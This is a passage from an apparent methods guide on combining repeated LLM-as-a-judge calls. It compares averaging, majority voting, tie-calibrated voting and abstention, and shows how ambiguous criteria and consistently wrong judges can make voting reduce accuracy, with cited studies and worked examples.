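| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 0.635 | 0.647 | 0.648 | 0.666 |
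| GPT-4o, without reasoning | 0.636 | 0.643 | 0.651 | 0.664 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with reasoning | 0.593 | 0.625 | 0.624 | 0.641 |

The mean also did best when the prompt lacked the scoring guide, the reference answer or both. Reasoning made almost no difference with the full prompt, but when both were missing, it raised the correlation for GPT-4o's mean score from 0.422 to 0.487.

Other studies have found more favourable results for reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that a judge scored an average of 84.45 on a multilingual benchmark with reasoning and 75.57 without it. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that removing reasoning made most judges less consistent, although some of the strongest stayed about as consistent or improved on hard comparisons. Both options are therefore worth testing in the pilot.

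When a judge scores each text separately, the scores may still tie too often to rank the texts. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), two responses received identical scores in 67% of pairs. Asking GPT-5 directly which response was better revealed differences that were lost in separate scoring.

### Votes for better, worse or the same

When a judge can call two replies equal, averaging its votes can hide the difference between consistent ties and disagreement between calls. Suppose a vote for the first reply counts as 1, a vote for the second as −1 and a tie as 0. Twelve tie votes average 0, and so do six votes for each reply, but only the tie votes show that the judge consistently considers the replies equal.

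Allowing ties can reduce position bias. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on 336 pairs of translations that people had rated as equal. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had to choose, the translation shown first received more votes than the second, by a margin of 14.5% of all votes. With ties allowed, the margin was 3.1% of all votes. But the share of ties ranged from 12.4% to 37.6% across three wordings of the prompt.

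Majority voting also ignores how decisive a vote was. A 5–4 vote and a 9–0 vote give the same label, although the first is weak evidence of any preference. Dadkhahi and colleagues' method uses the full counts: $c_+$ votes for the first reply, $c_-$ for the second and $c_0$ ties, out of $n$ calls split evenly between the two orders. It turns them into two quantities:

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{c_+ + 1}{c_- + 1}, \qquad t = \log\frac{c_0 + 1}{n + 1}$$

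The first measures how far one reply is ahead, and the second rises with the share of ties. A model with three fitted parameters, $\beta$, $\eta_0$ and $\gamma$, then gives the probability of each correct label:

$$p_+ = \frac{e^{\beta s}}{Z}, \qquad p_- = \frac{e^{-\beta s}}{Z}, \qquad p_0 = \frac{e^{\eta_0 + \gamma t}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the three probabilities add up to 1. The method returns the label with the lowest expected error, counting a reversed preference as two steps and a mistake involving a tie as one. This amounts to naming a winner only if its probability exceeds one half, and returning a tie otherwise.

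With the average parameters fitted for English–German translation, a 9–0 vote gives the first reply a 69% chance of being better, so the method returns that reply. A 5–4 vote gives it a 43% chance, so the method returns a tie even though no call voted for one. Such a tie is a cautious choice under uncertainty, and anyone publishing the labels should not present it as a finding that the replies are equally good.

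Fitting the parameters requires items with known correct labels. Dadkhahi and colleagues used about 5% of each dataset, typically 50 to 100 items, and error fell little beyond 60 to 80 items. Parameters fitted to translation generally worked poorly on other kinds of comparison, and vice versa.

The table shows accuracy with 12 votes from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last three tasks come from RewardBench 2, a benchmark of chatbot responses.

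| Task | Pairs whose correct label is a tie | Majority vote | Calibrated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English translation | 18.3% | 53.9% | 60.7% |
| English–German translation | 23.7% | 46.7% | 51.6% |
| Factuality | 53.3% | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Mathematics | 49.8% | 63.5% | 72.3% |
| Ties | 71.6% | 84.2% | 91.8% |

The calibrated method beat the majority vote on all eight tasks, but unlike the vote, it learned from labelled examples. On factuality, always answering "tie" would have scored 53.3%, well above the majority vote and only about three points below the calibrated method. The researchers created the ties in RewardBench 2 by pairing two accepted or two rejected responses, even though one rejected response can be worse than another.

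The translation results are more convincing because the correct labels came from six human ratings per pair. On Chinese–English, the calibrated judge with 12 votes agreed with the consensus of the other raters more often than seven of the eight raters did.

### Requiring more than half the votes

A stricter rule returns a label only if it has more than half the votes. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on votes from five rewordings of the same judge prompt, at a temperature close to 0. They compared four ways of combining the scores by their correlation with human scores:

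| Dataset | Most common score | Average | More than half | More than half, otherwise average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The more-than-half rule has the highest correlation on every dataset, but the comparison is probably uneven. The rule gives no score when no label has a majority, which Subasic and colleagues liken to discarding items on which human annotators disagree. Across all their tasks with more than two labels, a label had a majority in only 58.73% of cases. They do not report how many items each correlation covers. If the rule dropped the contested items, its correlations were calculated on easier items than the correlations for the average.

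The last column is a fairer test because it gives every item a score. Its result is higher than the plain average's on Upheld but lower on the other two datasets. Even the Upheld improvement is uncertain, since both methods have the same reported confidence interval, 0.48 to 0.62.

The method in the last column uses the most common score when a majority of votes agree and the average otherwise. It had a higher correlation than the most common score alone on all three datasets, which suggests that averaging helps most when the votes are scattered. The study did not compare rewordings with repeated runs of one prompt, so it does not show whether the different wordings or the extra votes helped.

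### When to vote, average or return no decision

Voting suits labels with no natural order, such as complaint categories, and decisions with two outcomes. If a company reviews every reply rated 4 or more for condescension, the analyst can turn each score into a yes or no and then use first-to-3. The scores 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5 would then give yes after three or four calls, whatever their order.

Averaging works well for scores used to rank texts, compare systems or track change over time. The analyst should fix the number of calls beforehand, because a first-to-k run always ends with a vote for the winning score, which can bias the average. Any rounding should wait until the end. If each item needs a whole-number score and the steps of the scale may be uneven, the median score from an odd number of calls is safer.

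"No decision" is appropriate when a wrong label would be worse than having a human review the item. First-to-3 voting with a cap of five valid votes returns a score only if that score gets three votes. If the judge gave each score with a probability equal to its share in the six-vote example, 25% of runs would end without a decision. Scores that cluster at opposite ends of the scale also need review, because their average describes neither group and the criterion may have two readings.

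A majority vote can also overrule a judge who correctly declines to choose a side. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined panels of three judges checking factual claims, with "conflicting evidence" as one of the labels. In 27 cases the panel wrongly chose a side, and in 13 of them one judge had declined to but was outvoted. A rule that chose a side only when no judge reported a conflict caught 89.3% of the conflicting cases. However, its accuracy on claims that the evidence did support or refute was 67%, against 78% for direct judging with the same labels.

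A majority threshold alone does not guarantee a particular error rate. *SCOPE* (2026) uses labelled comparisons to set a confidence threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted judgements below a chosen level, provided new items resemble the labelled ones. Anyone reporting accuracy after abstentions should also report the share of items left undecided, and compare methods on the same items.

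## When the samples read the criterion differently

Calls that judge whether the same customer-service reply is condescending can disagree for different reasons. One call may return no because it overlooked the sentence "Most people spot it straight away". Another may quote that sentence but return no because it takes condescension to require an air of superiority and finds none. The first no is a mistake under that call's own reading of the criterion, while the second follows correctly from a stricter reading than the one behind the yeses.

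Voting treats a no that comes from a slip the same as a no that comes from a different reading of the criterion. It removes slips as long as most calls avoid them, which is what the analyst wants. But it also removes the less common reading, which hides the fact that a careful labeller could have defended the opposite label. The analyst cannot tell from the vote counts alone which of the two has happened.

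A criterion can also be unclear when it has only one reading. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where a term has several distinct meanings, from vagueness, where one meaning has a fuzzy boundary. "Harmful" is ambiguous because the harm could be physical, emotional or reputational. "Tall" is vague because no exact height makes a person tall. Many terms are both, so a labeller who has settled on emotional harm must still decide how upsetting a message has to be to count. Some disagreement on borderline items will therefore remain whichever reading is chosen.

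### Testing for the cause

An analyst can separate slips from readings by making repeated calls with the reading left open, and then more calls with the reading fixed.

1. Take about 30 contested items from the pilot, plus ten on which every call agreed.
2. Make 20 calls on each item without early stopping. Ask each call to write one sentence on what the criterion requires before it gives a label, and do not suggest any readings.
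3. Hide the labels and group the sentences by meaning. Two sentences express different readings only if some text would get a different label under each.
4. Rewrite the criterion once for each common reading, so that no other reading fits, and make another 20 calls per item with each version.
5. Compare how often calls disagree in steps 2 and 4.

If different readings of the criterion caused the disagreement, calls will mostly agree once the criterion specifies one reading, and the label they agree on will differ between readings. If slips caused it, calls will keep disagreeing at about the same rate. Disagreement that persists under only one version of the criterion suggests that version is vague. If disagreement falls but every version gives the same label, the longer instructions probably just prevented slips.

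The results also show how much of the disagreement each cause explains. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, measured the ambiguity of policies by asking raters whether each policy permits particular cases. They split the disagreement on a case into a part within raters and a part between them, and the same split works with readings in place of raters. Let $w_r$ be the share of calls that used reading $r$, $\theta_r$ the probability of a yes with that reading fixed, and $\theta = \sum_r w_r\theta_r$ the overall probability of a yes. The chance that two calls disagree is then

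$$2\theta(1-\theta) = \sum_r w_r\, 2\theta_r(1-\theta_r) \;+\; 2\sum_r w_r(\theta_r-\theta)^2$$

The first term is the average disagreement within a reading, and the second comes from differences between readings.

Suppose 60% of calls on a reply use the looser reading of "condescending" and return yes 95% of the time, while 40% use the stricter reading and return yes 5% of the time. Then 59% of calls return yes, and two calls disagree 48.4% of the time. Slips within a reading account for 9.5 percentage points of this disagreement, and the difference between readings accounts for the other 38.9, or about four-fifths. A second reply might also get 59% yeses with every call using the same reading. Its vote counts would look identical, but all 48.4 points would come from disagreement within that reading. Voting would be a reasonable remedy only for this second reply.

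The predicted $\theta$ should match the share of yeses in step 2. If the stated readings predict 59% but the calls returned yes 80% of the time, those readings did not describe what was driving the labels.

Asking for a sentence about the criterion changes the prompt, so the analyst should also compare the step 2 labels with those from the pilot. A more serious problem is that a very strict version can remove disagreement by making almost every label "no". A control version can help, if it is about as long as the others but doesn't specify how to read the criterion. If disagreement falls just as far with the control, specifying the reading did not cause the drop.

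Asking a model how ambiguous the criterion is would be quicker, but it works poorly. Dong and colleagues wrote 20 university policies on free speech and had 30 American adults apply each policy to 20 real controversies. When simulated raters judged the same cases, their disagreement correlated with the humans' disagreement at 0.48, while a model's direct ratings of ambiguity correlated with it only weakly. On a second set of policies, where confident wording hid real disagreement, direct ratings produced nearly the reverse of the correct ranking. Dong and colleagues built that set to expose this weakness, so it shows that direct ratings can fail badly but not how often they do.

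### Why early stopping hides the smaller reading

If a judge uses one reading of the criterion in 20% of calls, and that reading gives a different label from the rest, 51% of first-to-3 votes will end 3–0 without that reading appearing. Stopping at a lead of 2 misses it more often, with 64% of votes ending 2–0 for the more common label. Both rules stop soonest on items where the less common reading has not yet appeared.

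The chance of missing the reading falls to 11% with ten calls and to 4% with 14. A reading used in 10% of calls needs 29 calls to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

The less common reading is easier to find across a whole dataset. Three calls on each of 200 replies make 600 calls, and about 120 of them would use a reading with a 20% share. An analyst who has saved the judge's reasoning can therefore find a second reading this common from ordinary first-to-3 runs. The analyst can't tell from those runs which replies would change label under the second reading, because about half the replies will have no call that used it.

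### Two readings at 60% and 40%

In a hypothetical set of 200 replies, 30 are condescending on both readings, 50 only on the looser one, and 120 on neither. The judge uses the looser reading on 60% of calls and the stricter on 40%, and applies each without error. Only the 50 replies whose label depends on the reading can get different labels on different calls.

| Votes per reply | Contested replies labelled yes | All replies labelled yes | Rerun agreement on contested replies |
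|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30.0% | 52% |
| 5 | 68% | 32.1% | 57% |
| 11 | 75% | 33.8% | 63% |
| 25 | 85% | 36.2% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 39.5% | 96% |

Under the stricter reading, 15% of the replies are condescending, and under the looser one, 40% are. Single calls give a rate of 30%, which matches neither. With more votes per reply, the verdict becomes more likely to be yes wherever the two readings disagree, and the total approaches 40%. The company's measured rate of condescending replies rises by about a third only because the analyst took more votes.

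An analyst who measured only rerun agreement would see it rise from 52% to 96%. The final labels would barely show that, in two out of five calls, the judge used a reading of the criterion under which 50 of the 80 condescending replies would be acceptable.

Voting also magnifies small changes in the judge. If a new prompt or model version cut the share of calls using the looser reading from 60% to 40%, single calls would label 25% of replies condescending instead of 30%. With 101 votes per reply, the rate would fall from 39.5% to 15.5%. The two sets of voted labels would disagree on nearly every contested reply, even though each set would be almost perfectly reproducible.

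### Three readings and a result that none of them gives

With three or more readings of the criterion, voting can produce a set of labels that matches none of them. For example, a judge might label three replies, x, y and z, using each of the readings below on a third of its calls.

| Reply | Condescension means belittling the customer's ability | Condescension means explaining the obvious | Condescension means talking as if to a child |
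|---|---|---|---|
| x | Yes | Yes | No |
| y | No | Yes | Yes |
| z | Yes | No | Yes |

Under the first reading, x and z are condescending; under the second, x and y; and under the third, y and z. Each reply gets a yes on two-thirds of calls, so with enough votes all three are judged condescending, even though only two are condescending under any one reading. The chance of this result is 30% with single calls, 49% with five votes per reply and 68% with eleven, and it approaches 100% as more votes are added.

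Someone inferring the criterion from these labels might conclude that it was "any two of the three features". That could be a good rule, but no call applied it and nobody at the company chose it.

When the samples split between two readings of the criterion, the voted labels follow one reading consistently if most samples use it on every reply. If most samples use the looser reading on some replies and the stricter on others, the voted labels will mix the two.

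### How much readings differ in practice

In one of the larger tests, reported in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked five open models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 rules from a document that Anthropic wrote to guide its Claude models. They measured disagreement in each conversation as the entropy of the five verdicts. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. That share was above 85% for two rules, one of which requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

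Unanimity among five judges is hard to reach. Five independent judges that each return the more common label 87% of the time would fail to agree unanimously in half of cases, so the 20 rules may include some that are only mildly unclear. For the judges to fail to agree in 85% of cases, each would have to return the more common label only about 68% of the time, which suggests that the models really did disagree about the worst rules.

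He and colleagues then told all five models to interpret the rules in the same way. They wrote 12 interpretive strategies based on how courts read statutes, including a narrow one that keeps to the text and a broad one that follows the rule's purpose. They tested these on the five most contested rules with 5,000 conversations. For every rule, disagreement was highest or close to highest when the prompt specified no strategy. Many strategies reduced disagreement over a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit. Naming a general approach to interpretation is evidently not enough for every criterion, and spelling out what the particular rule requires may work better.

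Judges with no instructions on how to read a criterion also tend to read it broadly. In conversations where the narrow and broad strategies gave opposite verdicts, all five models' default verdicts matched the broad strategy more often on average. On a few rules, including one about avoiding toxicity and other harms, most of the models favoured the narrow strategy. An analyst who doesn't specify a reading will therefore probably get a broad one, but needs to check each criterion separately.

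Rewriting the rules had a larger effect. For the five rules on which the strategies disagreed most, He and colleagues had a single Qwen model apply each of the 12 strategies, while a second model revised the rule to make the 12 verdicts agree. They then tested the new wordings on 5,000 conversations not used in the revision.

| Subject of the rule | Original wording | Revised wording | Mean entropy before | Mean entropy after |
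|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and slavery | Must discourage and oppose | Must not promote or condone | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy and property | Must respect | Must not infringe upon | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | Must respect | Must not contain content that violates | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | Must minimise | Must prioritise actions that reduce | 0.413 | 0.033 |
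| Long-term risks for humanity | Must minimise | Must prioritise actions that reduce | 0.337 | 0.016 |

If one of 12 verdicts differs from the rest, the entropy is 0.41 bits. Disagreement over the rule on threats to humanity was therefore equivalent to one differing verdict in every conversation before the revision, and in about 8% of conversations afterwards.

Some of the improvement probably comes from asking an easier question. A soup recipe neither opposes torture nor promotes it, so it arguably breaks the original rule but clearly satisfies the revised one. Most chatbot conversations have nothing to do with torture, and the new wording settles all of them. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that revision can change a rule's meaning and that the revised rule may not match its writer's intent. Anyone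 who revises a criterion this way should read a sample of the newly unanimous labels to check that they are as intended.

#### Readings that repeated calls to one model do not reveal

Models can agree on the simple part of a task and diverge on the part that requires interpretation. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium) analyse 1,260 public comments on a proposed US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food benefits. On average, each model correctly identified whether a comment supported or opposed the rule 93% to 96% of the time.

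Identifying a comment's main argument was much harder. When the models named it in their own words, all four agreed on 1.4% of comments and gave three or four different arguments for 78.3%. When they chose from 17 categories devised by nutrition researchers, they all agreed on 29.9% and gave three or four different answers for 12.4%.

Each model's answer in this comparison was already its most common one over five or ten runs, so the models disagreed even after voting within each model. More calls to any one model would have made its answer steadier without revealing the other models' answers.

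The 1.4% figure overstates the problem, because some of the labels differ little in meaning. One convenience-store worker wrote that minimum stocking levels would cause perishable food to spoil. GPT-5.4 labelled the argument "small store burden", Llama and Mistral called it small business impact, and Gemini called it inventory waste. Only Gemini's label refers to a clearly different argument.

Najera and colleagues argue that the fixed categories suppressed differences of interpretation without resolving them. One could equally say that the categories did what a clearer criterion should do. But the models' accuracy on the categories ranged from 41% to 70% when measured against one set of human labels, so their disagreements probably include mistakes as well as different interpretations.

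A person may also see readings that no model uses. In a smaller test on 40 comments, a human annotator labelled each comment, saw the models' labels and could then revise. The annotator changed 21 labels, and nine of the new ones expressed arguments that nobody had named in the first round. An analyst running the test for readings should therefore add any others they can think of, because making more calls will not reveal a reading the judge never uses.

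#### Labels that shift with the wording of the prompt

Yagubyan changed some majority verdicts by paraphrasing the prompt once. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning for sorting 500 questions by the type of answer they called for, such as a number, a person or a place. At temperature 0, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% depending on the prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 39.2% to 75.6%. GPT-4o mini did best when told to examine the meaning of the question, and worst when asked what kind of answer someone asking it would expect.

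GPT-4o mini gave the same label under two different prompts for 71% of the questions, on average. When each label was instead a majority vote over ten prompts, agreement between two such votes rose to about 95%. Part of that gain probably comes from overlap, since two groups of ten drawn from the same 20 prompts share five on average.

Liu found much less variation when the models rated 1,200 political claims on a six-step scale of truthfulness, and concluded that factual knowledge makes labels more stable. But the lower variation depends on giving partial credit for near misses. When labels had to match exactly, agreement between two prompts ranged from only 46% to 71%.

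The sorting task has correct answers, so a prompt that lowers accuracy is causing errors. Condescension has no answer key, so a shift in labels after rewording could reflect either errors or another legitimate reading of the criterion. If some prompts favour one reading and some another, voting across them can blend the readings. Before combining prompts, an analyst should check that the responses to each prompt state the same reading.

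### Checking a judge when two labels are reasonable

Different readings also complicate the usual way of validating a judge, which is to compare its labels with human ones. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of asking for a rating. Under forced choice, the rater must pick one label, so someone who can see both sides of the customer-service reply still has to answer yes or no. With a response set, the rater marks every label they consider reasonable, which in this case could be both.

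When a reply could reasonably be labelled either way, people and models forced to choose may pick different labels. A comparison of single labels counts that difference as an error by the judge, which can reverse the ranking of two judges. Suppose that 60 of 100 replies have one reasonable label and 40 could go either way, and that the human raters, forced to choose, answer yes to all 40.

| Judge | The 60 clear replies | The 40 open replies | Agreement with forced-choice labels | Labels within the human response sets |
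|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All correct | All labelled no | 60% | 100% |
| B | 40 correct | All labelled yes | 80% | 80% |

Judge B ranks above judge A under forced choice, even though B got a third of the clear cases wrong and A never returned an unreasonable label. With response sets, A ranks higher.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters with nine commercial models on 11 real rating tasks. In the worst case, forced-choice validation selected a judge that performed 31% worse than the one selected with response sets. The typical loss is smaller, but avoiding it only requires giving the raters and the judge a different instruction.

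Voting can make the misleading comparison worse. If judge A returned "no" on 60% of calls for the open replies, single calls would agree with the human labels on 76% of all replies. With 25 votes per reply, agreement would fall to about 66%, although every label would still be reasonable. If the judge leaned towards "yes" instead, voting would raise its score without improving any label.

### The case for one label and the case against

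Consistent treatment is the best reason to settle on a single label. If a company gives staff a warning for condescending replies, the same reply should not get a warning one day and pass the next. A single written standard also gives an employee something definite to appeal to. Single labels are also useful for training data, because many training methods require one label per example, and a model trained on a mixture of two readings may learn neither well.

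Dong and colleagues found no evidence that vague wording helps opponents agree, which is a reason people sometimes give for using it. In four public discussions in Taiwan and Austria, more ambiguous proposals were no more likely to win support from both of the main opinion groups. The result is a correlation and relies on ambiguity scores from simulated raters, but it doesn't support leaving a criterion vague to avoid disagreement.

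Gur-Arieh and colleagues, by contrast, warn of "ambiguity collapse", which happens when a model is given a word with several legitimate meanings and returns a single answer, bypassing the debate people would normally have over the meaning. For example, to comply with a law against library books that depict sex acts, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its catalogue instead of having people review each book.

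Gur-Arieh and colleagues see three differences between a model settling an ambiguous question and a person doing so. One model can apply the same interpretation to an enormous number of cases. Users often treat its output as the final answer, whereas they might weigh a colleague's view as one opinion. Interpretations by courts or professional bodies usually come with known procedures and named authors, so people can challenge them, while a model's typically come with neither.

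Several of the harms they list apply directly to voted labels. Borderline cases are put into definite categories, which hides that they were borderline. The model's values replace those of the person who asked, while the label looks neutral. If other people then reuse the labels as ground truth, the model's interpretation becomes the default. Their conceptual paper illustrates these harms with examples but does not measure how common they are. They also accept that a model often has to pick one interpretation to be useful.

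Most of these objections are more about how the label was chosen than about having only one. A company that writes the stricter reading into its criterion gets consistent labels, and its staff can see the choice and dispute it. A majority vote over unstated readings could give the same labels without anyone knowing there was a choice to make.

### Choosing what to do with several readings

Before choosing a remedy, the analyst has to decide what the labels are for. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) describes two traditions in annotation: prescriptive labelling, which is meant to get everyone to apply one interpretation, and descriptive labelling, which is meant to record the variation among legitimate judgements.

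The categories themselves may also be the problem. Rair and colleagues studied sentences from commercial documents that gave reasons to buy something. Each sentence was supposed to fit one category, such as performance or safety, and annotators answered nine yes-or-no questions to determine which. Nearly half of the sentences that fitted any category fitted more than one. Voting on such a sentence picks one of several correct labels, and rewording the questions will not help. The analyst has to allow several labels or state which category takes priority.

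If the readings concern the criterion itself, there are four options.

**Revising the criterion** is the best choice when the people responsible for it know what they meant. For the customer-service replies, one added sentence might be enough: "Impatience alone does not count; the reply must imply that the customer is less capable than others." Including a contested reply with its intended label also helps. The new wording then needs a fresh pilot.

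Sometimes the wording of a criterion cannot change, because it comes from a law, a published scale or an older dataset that the new labels must match. The analyst can then add an instruction on how the judge should interpret it. Anyone who publishes the labels should publish that instruction with them.

If users of the dataset will probably want different readings, the analyst can run a separate vote for each and publish the labels in separate columns. The contested items are those where the columns differ. If calls agree 95% of the time once the reading is fixed, two first-to-3 votes take about 6.3 calls per item. A single vote on a 60/40 mixture of the same readings takes 4.1 calls but doesn't show where the readings differ.

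Researchers who study disagreement may want the full label counts published, and these should come from a fixed number of calls. The counts show how often this judge returned each label, but people may not divide in the same proportions. *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge (2025)* trains judges to match the label distributions of human raters, but this requires several human ratings for each training item. If the labels come from several models, Najera and colleagues recommend keeping each label with the name of the model that produced it, so that a reviewer can see the alternatives and decide between them.

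## When the most common label is wrong

Voting can also make labels worse when the criterion has only one reasonable reading. Suppose a customer asks where the export button is and whether it works on phones, and the reply explains only where the button is. The criterion is whether the reply answers both questions, so the correct label is no. A judge that often stops checking once it has found one answer might return yes on 70% of calls. A single call would be correct 30% of the time, a first-to-3 vote 16% and an 11-call vote 8%.

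### Why voting helps some items and harms others

In this section, $p$ is the probability that a call returns the correct label, whether or not that label is the modal one, and $q = 1 - p$. Take a yes-or-no criterion and compare a vote of $2n - 1$ calls with a vote of $2n + 1$. The two extra calls change the winner only if one label led by a single vote and both extra calls go to the other label. They turn a wrong result into a correct one with probability $\binom{2n-1}{n}p^{n+1}q^{n}$, and a correct result into a wrong one with probability $\binom{2n-1}{n}p^{n}q^{n+1}$. The change in accuracy is the difference between the two:

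$$P_{2n+1} - P_{2n-1} = \binom{2n-1}{n}(pq)^n\,(p-q)$$

Every factor except $p - q$ is positive, so each extra pair of calls raises accuracy on an item if $p$ is above one half and lowers it if $p$ is below one half. The same holds for raising k by one in first-to-k, which returns the same label as a vote of 2k − 1 calls.

Accuracy over a whole dataset can rise and then fall as votes are added, because the factor $(pq)^n$ shrinks quickly when $p$ is far from one half and slowly when it is close. This happens, for example, when a judge is right on 80% of calls for 60% of the items and on 45% of calls for the other 40%.

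| Votes per item | Accuracy where $p$ = 80% | Accuracy where $p$ = 45% | Accuracy on all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 45% | 66% |
| 5 | 94% | 41% | 73% |
| 11 | 99% | 37% | 74% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 31% | 72% |
| 101 | 100% | 16% | 66% |

Accuracy on the easy items rises almost entirely in the first few votes, while accuracy on the hard items keeps falling. By 101 votes the overall gain has disappeared, and with more votes accuracy falls towards 60%, which is worse than a single call. If the judge were narrowly right on some items and clearly wrong on the others, accuracy could instead fall first and rise later. According to *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, researchers had already reported in 2024 that accuracy can rise and then fall as language models' votes are added, and explained it by a similar mixture of easy and hard questions.

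### A judge that did worse with nine votes than with one

Peng, Qi and colleagues observed this pattern in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* Their benchmark, RuVerBench, contains 2,458 yes-or-no checks on the work of AI agents, 1,615 on research reports and 843 on records of coding sessions. Each check tests whether the work meets one stated requirement, called a rubric. In one example, an agent rightly refused to reveal a secret key but mentioned the hidden instruction that told it to refuse. The rubric required it to keep such instructions private, so the correct label was no, but the judge answered yes.

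The researchers wanted rubrics with correct answers, so they removed about 6% of the original rubrics as ambiguous or impossible to verify. Two groups of people then labelled every item independently and agreed on 90.4%. The researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

The test of voting ran six judges nine times at temperature 1 on a fifth of the benchmark. The table shows how many points the judges gained or lost with voting on the coding items, compared with a single call. The score is balanced accuracy, averaged over four rubric categories.

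| Judge | 3 votes | 5 votes | 7 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.6 | −0.1 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +2.3 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +2.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.1 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.7 | +2.0 | +2.1 | +2.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +3.3 | +4.3 | +4.5 | +4.0 |

On coding, five of the six judges improved with more votes, mostly within the first three to five. The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. On the research reports, all six were slightly better with nine votes than with one, by 0.3 to 0.9 points.

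To explain its decline, Peng and colleagues divided the coding items by whether most of the nine calls had been correct. On 80.2% of the items they had, and accuracy approached 100% as votes were added. On the other 19.8%, accuracy fell:

| Votes per item | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where most calls were wrong | 10.5% | 6.5% | 4.4% | 2.4% | 0.0% |

Part of this pattern was guaranteed, because the researchers used the same nine calls to group the items and to measure the votes. An item entered the lower group only if at least five of its nine calls were wrong, so its nine-call vote had to be wrong. The final 0% would have appeared even if the judge had been guessing. A cleaner test would group the items using one set of calls and measure the votes using another.

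The 10.5% accuracy of a single vote is better evidence. A judge that guessed at random would average 36% on items selected in this way, so GPT-OSS-120B was repeating the same mistakes. At most about a quarter of the items in the lower group can have been close calls, where four of the nine votes were correct.

The size of the overall decline is less certain. Only about 17% of the coding rubrics in the full benchmark have "no" as their correct label, yet balanced accuracy gives them half the weight, so a few items can noticeably change the score. The nine-vote score also comes from a single nine-call vote on each item, since each item had only nine calls.

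The researchers read the judges' mistakes and found two common kinds. Some judges accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole requirement, as in the example of the reply that answers one question out of two. Others added requirements that the rubric did not contain. For instance, one rubric required the agent to write to the user in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro applied its own rule and approved English because the user had written in English. Such a mistake can recur on every call because it comes from how the judge approaches the task rather than from a chance oversight.

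When a judge's most common label is wrong, more votes cannot help, but a different prompt may. Telling the judge to accept only explicit and complete evidence raised the single-call score on the coding items by 8.5 points for GPT-OSS-120B and by 11.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B. But it lowered Kimi K2.6's score by 9.2 points, so analysts have to test a new prompt on labelled items with the judge they plan to use.

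### What two labelled calls reveal about voting

An analyst who knows the correct labels can find out from two calls per item how much voting might gain. Yi Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, derived the exact limits. Let $\mu$ be the accuracy of a single call and $\nu$ the share of items on which both calls are correct. A three-call vote is correct on an item with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$. The average of $p^2$ over the items is $\nu$, but two calls do not determine the average of $p^3$, so they leave a range for the accuracy of three votes, $A_3$:

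$$\nu + \frac{2(\mu-\nu)^2}{1-\mu} \;\le\; A_3 \;\le\; 3\nu - \frac{2\nu^2}{\mu}$$

The range is never wider than 12.5 percentage points.

Suppose an analyst labels 100 replies by hand and calls the judge twice on each. Both calls are correct on 64 replies, both are wrong on 24, and the calls disagree on 12. A single call is then correct 70% of the time ($\mu = 0.70$), and both calls are correct 64% of the time ($\nu = 0.64$). The formula gives an accuracy between 66.4% and 75.0% for three votes.

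With unlimited votes the range widens to between 58% and 82%. For example, the judge might always be right on 58 of the replies, always wrong on 18, and close to evenly split on the other 24. Two calls would then produce the counts above on average. If the judge is right slightly more than half the time on each of those 24, enough votes will get them all right and raise accuracy to 82%. If it is right slightly less than half the time, enough votes will get them all wrong and lower accuracy to 58%.

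Both ends of this range are 12 points from the single-call accuracy, and two calls also disagree 12% of the time. Voting cannot change accuracy by more than the rate at which two calls disagree, however many votes are used. On an item where $p$ is above one half, voting can add at most $1 - p$. Two calls on that item disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at least as large because $2p$ is at least 1. The same argument limits the loss when $p$ is below one half.

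This limit is useful because it needs no human labels. With a yes-or-no criterion, two calls disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong, so we can measure how often this happens by counting disagreements in an ordinary pilot. If two calls disagree on 4% of items, voting can't raise accuracy by more than four points, even if the judge is wrong on 20% of all items.

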